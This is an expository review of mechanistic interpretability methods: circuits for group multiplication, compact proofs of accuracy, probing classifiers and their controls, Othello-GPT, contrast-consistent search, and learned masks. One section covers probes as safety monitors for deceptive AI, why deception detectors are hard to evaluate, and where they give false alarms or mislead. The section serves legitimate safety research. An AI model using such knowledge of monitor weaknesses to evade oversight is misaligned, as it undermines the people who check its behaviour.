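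Their other example was a transformer that judges whether ten conditions, each of the form "x is true or y is false", can all hold at once. With five variables there are only 32 ways to assign true and false, and the network in effect tries them, using 34 neurons that each respond to certain assignments. Palumbo and colleagues wrote a simple description of these neurons and used a standard algorithm to learn a more complicated one. The simple description was worse at predicting the pattern of active neurons, getting it wrong for about 31% of inputs compared with 18% for the complicated one. But it was better at predicting the network's final answers, getting only 0.3% wrong compared with 1.3%.

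### The dispute over group multiplication

A group is a collection of operations that one can combine and undo. The rotations of a clock hand form a group, and combining them is modular addition. The 120 ways to rearrange five cards, called permutations, form another group, S5. Multiplying two permutations means carrying out one after the other, and the order matters. In the disputed task, a network with one hidden layer receives two permutations and must output their product.

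Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that such networks multiply matrices. A representation assigns a matrix to every member of a group so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the members. For instance, a rotation has a 2 × 2 matrix of sines and cosines, and multiplying two of these adds their angles. A permutation of five cards has a 5 × 5 matrix of zeros and ones that reorders a list of five numbers. A representation is irreducible if it doesn't split into smaller ones. The 5 × 5 representation splits because reordering five equal numbers changes nothing. Setting aside the direction in which all five numbers are equal leaves an irreducible representation by 4 × 4 matrices, called the standard representation.

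In Chughtai and colleagues' account, the network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them in the hidden layer, and multiplies the result by the inverse of the matrix for each candidate answer c. It scores c by the trace of this product, the sum of the numbers on its diagonal. If c is correct, the product is the identity matrix, which has the largest trace. For rotations the trace is 2 cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p), so the clock formula is a special case.

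Two results seemed to support the explanation by Chughtai and colleagues. The traces for two irreducible representations explained 84.8% of the variation in one S5 network's scores. When the researchers removed the part of the hidden layer that matched the product of the 4 × 4 matrices, the loss rose from almost zero to 7.55, which is worse than guessing.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) used the same setup in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and found no sign of matrix multiplication, except for a simple representation that assigns each permutation 1 or −1 depending on whether it takes an even or odd number of swaps. They explained the networks through cosets and subgroups, which are smaller groups inside a group. Among the six orders of three cards, 123 and 213 form a subgroup because combining them never moves card 3 from last place. The cosets of a subgroup are shifted copies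 of it that divide up the whole group. Here they are {123, 213}, {132, 231} and {312, 321}, which sort the orders by the position of card 3.

Most hidden neurons received inputs that depended only on the cosets of the two permutations. In a typical case, the two inputs cancel when the product belongs to a particular coset, such as the permutations that put card 5 first. If the neuron fires, the product can't be in that coset. The 25 combinations of card and place together identify the permutation. In 126 of 128 networks, Stander and colleagues could remove every neuron that lacked the coset pattern without losing accuracy. Swapping the embeddings of the first and second permutations cut accuracy to about 1%, as their account predicted.

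The same scores could support both accounts because the trace of a 5 × 5 permutation matrix is a count. If ab and c put three of the five cards in the same places, the trace for c is 3. Stander and colleagues proved a more general link between traces and the number of cosets that ab and c share. A network that counts cosets therefore produces scores that look like traces.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, concluded that both teams had correctly described individual neurons but had missed how the neurons work together. They found that the weights contain a set of vectors that the representation's matrices only rearrange. For permutations of three cards, such a set could be the corners of an equilateral triangle, since each permutation corresponds to a rotation or reflection that moves corners onto corners. For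 the standard representation of S5, the set consists of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions.

Write v and v′ for any two vectors in the set, u for a fixed direction, and ρ(g) for the matrix of g. Given permutations x and y, the score of candidate z is

score(z) = −Σ (v · ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)v′) × ReLU(u · (v − v′)),

where the sum covers all 25 ordered pairs and at least one neuron handles each pair. If z is the right answer, x⁻¹zy⁻¹ is the identity and its matrix leaves v′ where it is. The dot product is then 1 when v and v′ are the same vector, but in those cases the ReLU factor is zero. For every other pair the dot product is −¼, the lowest value available, so the minus sign makes the total as high as possible. A wrong z moves some v′ onto a different v with a positive ReLU factor, which lowers the score.

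This account also explains why networks in Chughtai and colleagues' experiments learned the standard representation much more often than another one of the same dimension. The smallest set for the other representation has ten vectors, so a full circuit needs at least 100 neurons, compared with 25 for the standard representation.

Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that the coset account could not fit, and the results again favored that account. The original results were therefore only weak evidence for the coset account, although the interventions could have refuted it.

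### Proofs that use an explanation

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed a stricter test in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They count an explanation as good if it shortens a proof that the network is right on at least a certain share of all inputs. Running the network on every input gives the exact share, but this is slow and requires no understanding. Stating that the accuracy is at least 0% requires no calculation, but the bound is vacuous, meaning true but useless. A good explanation should give a bound close to the true accuracy with much less work than running every input.

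A program called a verifier takes the network's weights and an explanation and returns a lower bound on the network's accuracy. The verifier must be sound, meaning that the bound never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the explanation. If it accepted explanations without checking them, someone could claim that the network is always right and receive a guarantee of 100% accuracy. A sound verifier uses the explanation to decide what to calculate and checks the result against the weights, so a false explanation can only make the bound too low.

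Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 attention-only transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, then copies what it attends to. The verifier has to use the worst case for anything this explanation doesn't cover.

| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
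|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Split the network into three paths and check each exhaustively | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Use the whole explanation | 70.2% | 2 million |

Splitting the network into three paths reduces the proof's computation by a factor of about four million and lowers the bound by less than five percentage points. Using the whole explanation saves more computation, but it simplifies the network further, and the verifier must assume the worst case for every simplification. Among proofs that simplified the attention weights, the bound tended to be higher when the network's weights were closer to the simplified version, so the bound reflects how faithful the explanation is, as a measure of explanations should.

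### The result for S5

Wu and colleagues applied the method to the dispute. Their verifier works as follows:

1. It builds an idealised network, which follows the explanation exactly.
2. It calculates the idealised network's margin, the lead of the right answer over the best wrong one.
3. It calculates how much the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones.
4. It counts the inputs for which the margin is larger than the possible difference.

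If the right answer leads by 10 in the idealised network, and the differences between the idealised and real networks can reduce that lead by at most 4, the right answer must also lead in the real one. The explanation saves time in the second step because the idealised score depends only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, so the lead is the same for all 14,400 pairs of permutations and a single run is enough.

The researchers trained 100 networks on S5. The verifier based on cosets gave a lower bound of 0% accuracy for every network, while the verifier based on the new account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of them. This second verifier took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input. The time saved is small for S5 but should increase for larger groups, because the brute-force time grows with the cube of the group's size and the verifier's only with the square.

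Most guarantees were close to either 100% or 0%, although the networks themselves were almost always right. Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found that many of these networks did not fit the explanation. In some, the direction u varied from one pair of vectors to another. These networks also had higher losses and larger weights, as if training had settled on a poorer solution. In others, some pairs were missing. Either departure breaks the symmetry that lets a single run stand for all inputs. Among the 55% of networks with neither departure, the average guarantee was 91.7%.

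Neither a test of accuracy nor the patterns that the two earlier teams described would have separated these networks from the rest, since every network had both patterns. Wu and colleagues learned from the failed proofs that they understood only about half of their networks. This is an advantage of proofs over an average score, which could have hidden the difference.

A vacuous bound is weaker evidence against an explanation than a tight bound is for it, because the bound also depends on how the informal explanation was turned into a verifier. Wu and colleagues wrote the verifier for their rivals' coset account themselves, and they acknowledge that some of its worst-case assumptions may have been stronger than necessary. The 0% result shows that the coset account, as they formalised it, leaves too much open to guarantee anything. It doesn't show that the cosets are irrelevant, since the new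 account also implies the coset pattern.

### Noise and size

A proof also exposes steps that a written algorithm names without explaining. Nanda and colleagues described what enters and leaves the MLP layer in their addition network, but not how its neurons get from one to the other. Zhong and colleagues checked that step for the pizza by running every input. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, filled the gap for the pizza networks. With w = 2πk/p, and with the integral taken over a full circle,

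∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a+b−c)).

The right-hand side is the score the network needs, apart from the factor for distance. Each neuron has its own angle φ and contributes one thin rectangle to the area under the curve, so the layer approximates the integral. The weights fit this description closely, since the angle in a neuron's output weights is almost exactly twice the angle in its input weights. Yip and colleagues used the integral to bound the layer's error without running the network on every pair of numbers, and found the same structure in another 150 transformers.

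Noise is harder to deal with. Gross and colleagues approximated a product of several weight matrices by its single largest component, and the error was small. When they approximated each matrix separately, which would have taken less computation, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the bound became trivial. In the real network the small errors mostly don't reinforce each other, but a proof needs a reason for this, and Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short one exists. They suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens, which would give up the certainty of a proof.

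This matters more in deep networks, where errors pass through many layers. *Evaluating Explanations* recommends compact proofs for measuring the accuracy and simplicity of any mechanistic explanation, but these proofs cover only one-layer transformers and networks with a single hidden layer. They also require a precise definition of the right answer and of the inputs to average over, which modular addition has but most questions people have about language models lack.

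## Probes that read information from activations

Researchers can use probes on language models of any size because probes, unlike compact proofs, need only labelled examples. However, the results are easy to misread.

### Training and scoring a probe

To make a probe, a researcher chooses a property, such as a word's part of speech, and labels many examples with it. The researcher runs the network on each example and saves the activation h from one layer and position. Gradient descent then adjusts the probe's weights, but not the network's, until the probe predicts the labels from the activations. A linear probe computes

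p = softmax(Ah + b).

The matrix A and the vector b give each label a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. With only two labels, this amounts to one direction in the space of activations and a cut-off along it. A nonlinear probe is itself a small neural network, for example

p = softmax(W₂ ReLU(W₁h)).

Researchers usually score a probe by its accuracy on examples that were not in the training data. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) asks whether an accuracy of 87.8% would be high or low. To judge such figures, researchers have compared them with the accuracy of always guessing the most common label, of a model built specially for the task, and of a probe on an untrained network, as in the random-network control.

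A probe can be highly accurate even if the network did not compute the property that the probe predicts. For example, "love" is a noun in "love is blind" but can also be a verb. A probe that labels it correctly may be reading a part of speech that the network computed from the context. Or the activation may encode only which words the sentence contains, with the probe inferring the grammar itself or having memorised that "love" is usually a noun.

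### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise. They trained probes to predict 45 part-of-speech tags from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so "table" might always be tagged as a past-tense verb. Because the tags are random, there is no reason for a network to represent them, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

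| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 neurons | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 neurons | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe gained 0.1 points on the real tags and more than 21 on the random ones, so its extra capacity went almost entirely into memorising. Shrinking the hidden layer reliably helped, but dropout, the most popular way to constrain a probe, did not. Choosing a probe is harder for the more complex task of finding the word that each word grammatically depends on. A nonlinear probe beat a simpler one on this task by 92.3% to 89.0%, but it scored 93.0% on the control task. The activations may hold some syntax in a form that the simpler probe can't read, or the nonlinear probe may have learned the syntax itself.

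Selectivity can also change the comparison between networks. A linear probe scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained layer that received ELMo's word vectors, so accuracy alone shows almost no benefit from training. On the random tags, however, the probe scored about 65% on ELMo's layer and 76% on the untrained one, which means word identity was harder to read from the trained layer. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the probe on the trained layer must have relied more on something the network had learned.

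Control-task accuracy also depends on the network, not only on the probe. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, ran a control task on GPT-2 with trained and with random weights. With random weights, a linear probe's accuracy on random tags fell from 48.8% to 35.8%, and a nonlinear probe's from 69.6% to 45.7%. They also tried a method that trains a prefix for GPT-2's prompt instead of a separate classifier. On random weights, this method barely beat guessing the most common tag, which suggests it was the least able of the three to learn the task by itself. It also had the lowest selectivity, so a researcher who used only one of these controls could have ranked it either best or worst.

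### The argument for the most powerful probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the idea that probes should be weak. If the aim is to find out how much information an activation R carries about a tag T, the natural measure is their mutual information,

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag T before one sees the activation R, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty afterwards. Nobody can calculate H(T | R) exactly, but a probe's expected loss is never smaller than it. Subtracting that loss from H(T) gives a lower bound on the information the activation carries about the tag, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. For English, H(T) was 3.61 bits and a strong probe on the language model BERT had a loss of 0.23 bits, so the activations carry at least about 3.38 bits. Pimentel and colleagues also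 ask why a probe shouldn't memorise, since much of knowing a language is remembering words.

They point out an awkward consequence of their argument, which is that a perfect probe would reveal something about English but nothing about BERT. BERT almost certainly gives different activations to different sentences, so in principle one could recover the sentence from its activations. The activations then contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. The same would be true of an untrained network that kept its inputs distinct. Mutual information therefore can't distinguish a network that has analysed a sentence from one that has only preserved it.

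Pimentel and colleagues accept that a network may make information easier to extract, but they leave "ease of extraction" undefined. It matters in their own experiments, which compared BERT with fastText, a model that gives each word one vector regardless of context. In six of eleven languages, BERT's activations seemed to carry slightly less information about parts of speech than the fastText vectors. Under their assumptions, BERT's activations can't carry less, because one could recover each word from its activation and look up its fastText vector. The estimates must therefore partly reflect how hard the probes were to train.

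Pimentel and colleagues are right that a weak probe measures information poorly. But explaining a network requires knowing what it has already computed, and for that, the ease of extracting information is more useful than the total amount.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how easily a probe can extract labels from activations. Their measure is the smallest number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations.

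1. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without compression.
2. Alice and Bob each train an identical probe on the labels sent so far.
3. Alice uses the probe's predictions to compress the next batch. A label to which the probe gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so one with probability ½ costs 1 bit and one with probability ⅛ costs 3.
4. They train again on the larger set and continue until Bob has every label.

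The total code length is short only if the probe learns quickly from few examples. On ELMo's first layer, a probe with two hidden layers scored 97.5% on real tags and 91.9% on random ones, but the real tags took 96 kilobits to send and the random ones took 515. On the word vectors below that layer, the probe was more accurate on the random tags, by 96.3% to 93.7%, yet they took 302 kilobits, compared with 173 for the real tags. Researchers do not have to weaken the probe to use this method, and the code lengths stayed stable across ten probe settings.

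### Removing the property

Information can be easy to extract from a network that never uses it. Belinkov describes an experiment in which researchers trained networks on data where a property had the same value in every example, so the property could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict it from those networks' activations.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses a property by removing it from the activations. They trained a linear probe on the activations, removed the directions it relied on, and trained another probe on what remained, repeating this until no probe beat guessing the most common label by more than one percentage point. They then passed the altered activations to BERT's word-prediction layer. Since any damage to an activation may hurt performance, they also removed the same number of random directions for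 comparison. BERT's accuracy before removal was about 94%.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Word prediction after removal (%) | After removing random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

A probe identified with 85% accuracy where phrases start, compared with 59% for guessing, yet deleting this information did not hurt the model's performance. Across six properties, the probe's accuracy did not predict how much the deletion hurt performance, although six is a small sample for a correlation.

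The null result for phrases has limits. BERT could see the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, deleting information about where phrases start lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, slightly more than deleting random directions did. They also suggest that earlier layers may already have used the information. The method removes only what a linear probe can find, so information encoded nonlinearly may survive. Positive results can also be doubtful. Deleting grammatical relations between words required removing 738 directions, and removing 738 random ones did nearly as much damage.

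The gap between what a probe can read and what a network does is especially clear in letter counting. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked Llama, Qwen and Gemma models how often a letter occurs in a word. The correct answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, and most of the models did little better than chance. Yet linear probes recovered the right count with more than 80% accuracy in most layers, including when the model answered wrongly. No word appeared in both the training and test data, so the probes couldn't have relied on memorised words.

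Datta and colleagues conclude that the models compute the right count and that their last layers suppress it. The first claim goes a little too far. The probes show that the models hold the information needed for the count, but not that they compute the total. A linear probe can add, so if an activation records which letters each part of the word contains, the probe's weights could produce the total.

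### The board inside Othello-GPT

The choice of labels can mislead even when the network uses the information. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random games of Othello, in which two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip the opponent's discs by trapping them in a line. The network saw only lists of moves such as "E3" and learned to predict a legal next move. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. Memorisation can't explain this accuracy, because a version trained without a quarter of the possible games did nearly as well on a test that included them.

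Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than their error rate of about 27% on a random network. Nonlinear probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time, but about 25% of the time on a random network, which showed that they weren't working out the whole board by themselves. To test whether the network used this board, the researchers changed its activations by gradient descent until the probe classified one square as a different colour. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. It seemed to represent the board nonlinearly.

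Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed only the probes' labels, from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours", relative to the player whose turn it was. In their tests, the accuracy of linear probes rose from about 75% to over 99%.

Linear probes couldn't reliably recover the colours because colour is an XOR of two facts. A square is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's turn, and a linear probe can't combine ownership and turn in this way. About half the squares are empty on average, so a probe that identified those and guessed the colours of the rest would score about 75%, which is where the linear probes stalled. A nonlinear probe can combine the two facts. The board it read was really in the activations, but the probe did the translation into black and white.

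Nanda and colleagues could also edit the board by adding the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activations. After they flipped a disc, the predicted moves contained 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 without the edit and 0.12 with the earlier nonlinear method. Since both methods worked, the success of the earlier one had confirmed that the network used the board but had not shown how the network stored it. The random-network control had not revealed the mistake either. Nanda and colleagues found it by making a better guess about what the network might represent, and they warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model.

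The corrected account is also incomplete. From about the middle of the game, the network often identified the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the whole board became readable. Editing the internal board still changed the network's moves late in the game, so it may use a shortcut alongside the board. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a one-layer version makes legal moves about 95% of the time and that a linear probe can read the board from it, but editing that board does not change its moves as expected. A probe can therefore give nearly the same result whether or not the network uses the board.

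### Searching for what a model knows

In Othello, a simple program can supply the right labels. Nobody has such a program for what a language model knows, which may differ both from what it writes and from what researchers believe. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, therefore tried to find this knowledge without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". After a normalisation step that removes the average difference between "Yes" and "No" texts, it trains a linear probe that gives the two texts probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true. The probe minimises

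[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term stops the probe from outputting 50% every time. Burns and colleagues argued that few features of a language model other than truth would be consistent in this way.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can bring both terms of the loss to zero by tracking any yes-or-no feature of the question. For example, a probe could track whether the question has an even number of letters, setting p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 if it does, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 if it doesn't. The proof does not show that a linear probe could express such a feature or that training would find it, so Farquhar and colleagues also tested what the method finds in practice.

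In one experiment, researchers trained a probe on activations from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, using film reviews. With ordinary prompts, the probe separated positive reviews from negative ones. When the researchers added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, the probe's accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and in many runs it identified the added word perfectly. The runs differed only in the probe's random starting weights.

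A more realistic version of the experiment inserted a character's opinion, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". The probe then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In another experiment, the prompt described Alice as someone who always gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism, but it did not include her answer to the question. On texts about companies, almost half of the probes gave the answer Alice would give, although they remained accurate on other topics.

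The added words and Alice's stated opinion also threw off two simpler methods that ignore consistency. One of these, which finds the direction along which the activations vary most, agreed with contrast-consistent search more often than their accuracies would predict. The consistency requirement, which was the reason to believe the probe had found knowledge, apparently had little effect. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), a later attempt to improve the method, notes that even after normalisation, the most prominent remaining feature may not be knowledge.

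Farquhar and colleagues also caution that the probe that seemed to track Alice's opinion might only have checked whether the word "positive" in her opinion matched the one in the answer. They expect future methods to have similar trouble, because representing what many different people believe helps a model predict internet text, and each set of beliefs can be consistent.

### Deception probes and monitors

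Despite these problems, researchers have started using probes to monitor models while they run. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how probes went from diagnostic tools to active safety monitors, and cites probes that detect high-stakes conversations and hidden deceptive intent. These probes reuse activations the model has already computed, so they need much less compute than having a second language model read all the text.

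A probe used as a detector requires a different kind of trust from one used as an explanation. An explanation is wrong if the probe computed the property itself or if the network ignores the property. A detector can do some of the computation itself, and it can read information that the network ignores, as long as it stays accurate on new cases. The phrase-start probe on BERT could be a good phrase detector even though BERT's last step seems not to need the information. But a detector has to keep working when users, topics and models change, and showing that the network uses a property on a fixed set of prompts doesn't guarantee that.

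For deception, even the detector's accuracy is hard to establish. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. A false statement isn't enough to show strategic deception, which depends on what the model is trying to do. If researchers instruct a model to lie, a probe trained on the results may learn to recognise the instruction or the role, much as the probes above learned Alice's opinion. A high score on such data may therefore measure how well the probe detects something that merely accompanies deception in the test set. Smith and colleagues consider several workarounds and judge them useful but insufficient on their own.

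Even with good labels, a probe for something rare can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a probe catches 99% of deceptive conversations and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. If one conversation in 10,000 is deceptive, about 99% of the probe's alarms are false. Researchers often report the AUC instead, which is the chance that a random deceptive conversation scores higher than a random honest one. The AUC does not depend on how rare deception is, so it does not measure what share of alarms would be false.

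*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), an audit of monitors for AI agents, cites a case where an AUC of 0.998 did not mean that the monitor had identified malicious content. It also cites a predictor that scored 0.94, but agents became less successful when people intervened based on its warnings. Where access to activations improves predictions, the audit treats the gain as limited predictive value, "not evidence of privileged or causal state".

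## Learned masks that select part of a network

A learned mask is a set of on/off switches over a network's existing weights, components or connections. Gradient descent sets the switches so that the part left on performs some task. Unlike a probe, a mask adds no weights that could learn part of the task. But masks can also turn networks with random weights into good classifiers, so a successful mask doesn't prove that the network already contained what the mask uncovers.

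### How to train a mask

Gradient descent can't adjust a switch gradually if the switch can only be 0 or 1. Researchers therefore train a softer version and round it at the end. A common recipe, with minor variations, goes as follows:

1. Freeze the network's weights and give each switch an adjustable number θ. A higher θ makes the switch more likely to be on.
2. At each training step, draw a random u between 0 and 1 and calculate s = σ((log(u/(1−u)) + θ)/β). The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how close to the ends of that range s tends to fall.
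3. Stretch and clip the result: z = min(1, max(0, 1.2s − 0.1)). If s is 0.95, the stretched value is 1.04 and z is 1. If s is 0.05, the stretched value is −0.04 and z is 0. An s of 0.5 leaves the switch half on.
4. Run the network with each part scaled by its z. Adjust every θ to reduce the task loss plus a penalty on the expected share of switches that are not fully off.
5. After training, round each switch to 0 or 1, for instance at a threshold of 0.5.

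Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, used masks as an alternative to probes. For three language tasks, they trained masks over BERT's neurons and a small classification head that turns the final activations into labels. They compared each mask with a probe that had one hidden layer, and repeated both on a copy of BERT with random weights.

| Task (score out of 100) | Mask, trained BERT | Probe, trained BERT | Mask, random BERT | Probe, random BERT |
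|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 93.4 | 90.3 | 71.5 | 69.2 |
| Grammatical relations | 86.9 | 76.7 | 39.8 | 42.8 |
| Named entities | 87.9 | 84.8 | 30.8 | 53.3 |

The masks scored higher than the probes on the trained network. On random weights, where a low score was the aim, they scored much lower for named entities. This second advantage is less general than the last row suggests, because the mask scored slightly higher than the probe on parts of speech. When Cao and colleagues kept BERT's trained word embeddings and randomised only the layers above them, masks and probes scored within 1.3 points of each other on every task.

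The paper's best evidence that a mask can find something already present comes from using very few switches. A mask with one switch for each of BERT's 72 large weight matrices still did well on parts of speech and grammatical relations, and 72 yes-or-no choices are far too few to encode a grammar. However, that count excludes the trained head, which may account for some of that performance.

### Masks over connections

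For a circuit, researchers usually want to know which components communicate, so Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, put the switches on connections, or edges. In their method, component i receives

Σⱼ [zⱼᵢyⱼ + (1 − zⱼᵢ)ỹⱼ],

where yⱼ is the output of an earlier component j on the real prompt and ỹⱼ is its output on a corrupted one, such as the same sentence with another name. Turning a switch off amounts to activation patching along one edge. Bhaskar and colleagues trained the switches to make the circuit's predictions match the full model's, which gives the mask less reason to solve the task better than the model does.

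The best-known alternative, ACDC, patches one edge at a time, measures the effect, and permanently removes the edge if the effect is below a threshold. The number of steps grows with the number of edges, and testing edges individually can miss how they interact. A faster method, attribution patching, estimates the effect of every edge at once from gradients, but the estimates can be poor.

Bhaskar and colleagues compared the three on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, with 96.6% of the edges removed. They scored each circuit by KL divergence, which is zero when its predicted probabilities equal the model's. With 200 sentences, ACDC took more than five hours and scored 0.92, edge pruning took 46 minutes and scored 0.25, and attribution patching took 21 seconds and scored 3.47. With 100,000 sentences, edge pruning took 51 minutes, while ACDC was too slow to run. *Discovering Transformer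 Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* uses attribution patching to make a shortlist for edge pruning, and reports a 46% gain in speed over baseline methods. Changing the ablation method can reverse the rankings, as Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) note in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*.

ACDC keeps an edge if removing it measurably harms the performance of the remaining network. Mask training can select any combination of edges that reproduces the full network's outputs, including edges that did something else before the rest of the network was switched off. The lower KL divergence of trained masks therefore shows that they match the full network's outputs more closely, but not necessarily its computation.

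Edge pruning also works on much larger models. CodeLlama-13B has 3,872,820 edges at this level of detail, and a circuit of 1,041 of them evaluated expressions such as "(not False) and True" with 79.25% accuracy, compared with 82% for the whole model. Although these accuracies are similar, the circuit gave the same answer as the model on only 90% of the questions. Bhaskar and colleagues examined only a small region of this circuit by hand.

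### How much freedom a mask has

Suppose a network has 1,000 edges and the mask keeps 50. The number of possible circuits is

1000! / (50! × 950!) ≈ 9.5 × 10⁸⁴ ≈ 2²⁸².

Choosing one of these masks takes about 282 bits of information, or the answers to 282 yes-or-no questions. Choosing a mask that keeps 500 edges takes about 995 bits.

The number of circuits a mask can select limits what it can fit, regardless of what the network learned. If someone labels 300 prompts "yes" or "no" at random, there are 2³⁰⁰ possible labellings, and each circuit produces only one, so at most about one in 200,000 labellings can have a circuit that fits it perfectly. With 200 prompts, there are fewer possible labellings than circuits, so this count doesn't rule out a perfect fit for any of them. The mask may fit fewer labellings than the limit allows, because many circuits may behave alike and training may not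 find the ones that fit.

By the same calculation, specifying the 1,041-edge circuit in CodeLlama takes about 13,800 bits. The 3,840 true-or-false answers in its training set contain at most 3,840 bits, so it is essential to test the circuit on new expressions, as Bhaskar and colleagues did. Earlier work often scored circuits on the same examples used to find them.

Testing on new examples rules out memorisation, but not a circuit that the mask created. If only one in 2¹⁰⁰ possible circuits performed a task by accident, a mask that chose among 2²⁸² circuits could still find about 2¹⁸² that did. Some of these could work just as well on new examples.

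### Good classifiers inside random networks

In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) trained masks on networks whose weights stayed at their random starting values. One such network recognised handwritten digits with 95.3% accuracy, compared with 97.7% for a network with trained weights. With random masks, accuracy stayed at the 10% expected from guessing. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the best masked network reached 76.5% and the trained one 78.3%. To get that 76.5%, the researchers also gave the random weights in each layer the same size and rescaled them to make up for those the mask removed.

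Earlier experiments had shown that setting a weight to zero helped most when training would have moved it towards zero. The researchers concluded that "masking is training", because choosing which weights to delete means choosing new values for them, even though the only new value available is zero.

Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, did the same on ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs. They gave every weight a score, kept the weights with the top 30% of scores in each layer, and trained only the scores. With its mask, a large random network, Wide ResNet-50, reached 73.3% accuracy on images outside the training set, the same as a smaller network, ResNet-34, with trained weights. Training all the weights of Wide ResNet-50 gave 78.1%. In experiments on CIFAR-10, accuracy was highest when the mask kept between 30% and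 70% of the weights, where the most masks are possible. Widening the network also helped, even when the mask kept the same number of weights, so the gain came from having more weights to choose from.

Masking random weights can also work for language tasks. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, made the layers of a translation model by applying several masks to one set of random weights. With trained word embeddings added, the model achieved 98% of a trained transformer's score on one translation benchmark and 92% on another.

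Theorems explain why this is possible. *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis (2020)* proved that a large enough random network contains a subnetwork about as accurate as any target network with bounded weights. According to *Logarithmic Pruning is All You Need (2020)*, the random network in that proof has to be polynomially larger than the target. *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum (2020)* reduced the required increase in size to a logarithmic factor.

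The idea behind the smaller bound can be illustrated with a single weight. Suppose the target weight is 0.30 and the random network has parallel routes with weights 0.62, −0.35, 0.18, −0.81 and 0.47. Keeping −0.35, 0.18 and 0.47 gives exactly 0.30. Five numbers have 32 subsets, and each additional number doubles that total, so the closest sum approaches the target very quickly as numbers are added. A full proof has to match all the weights at once and account for the ReLUs.

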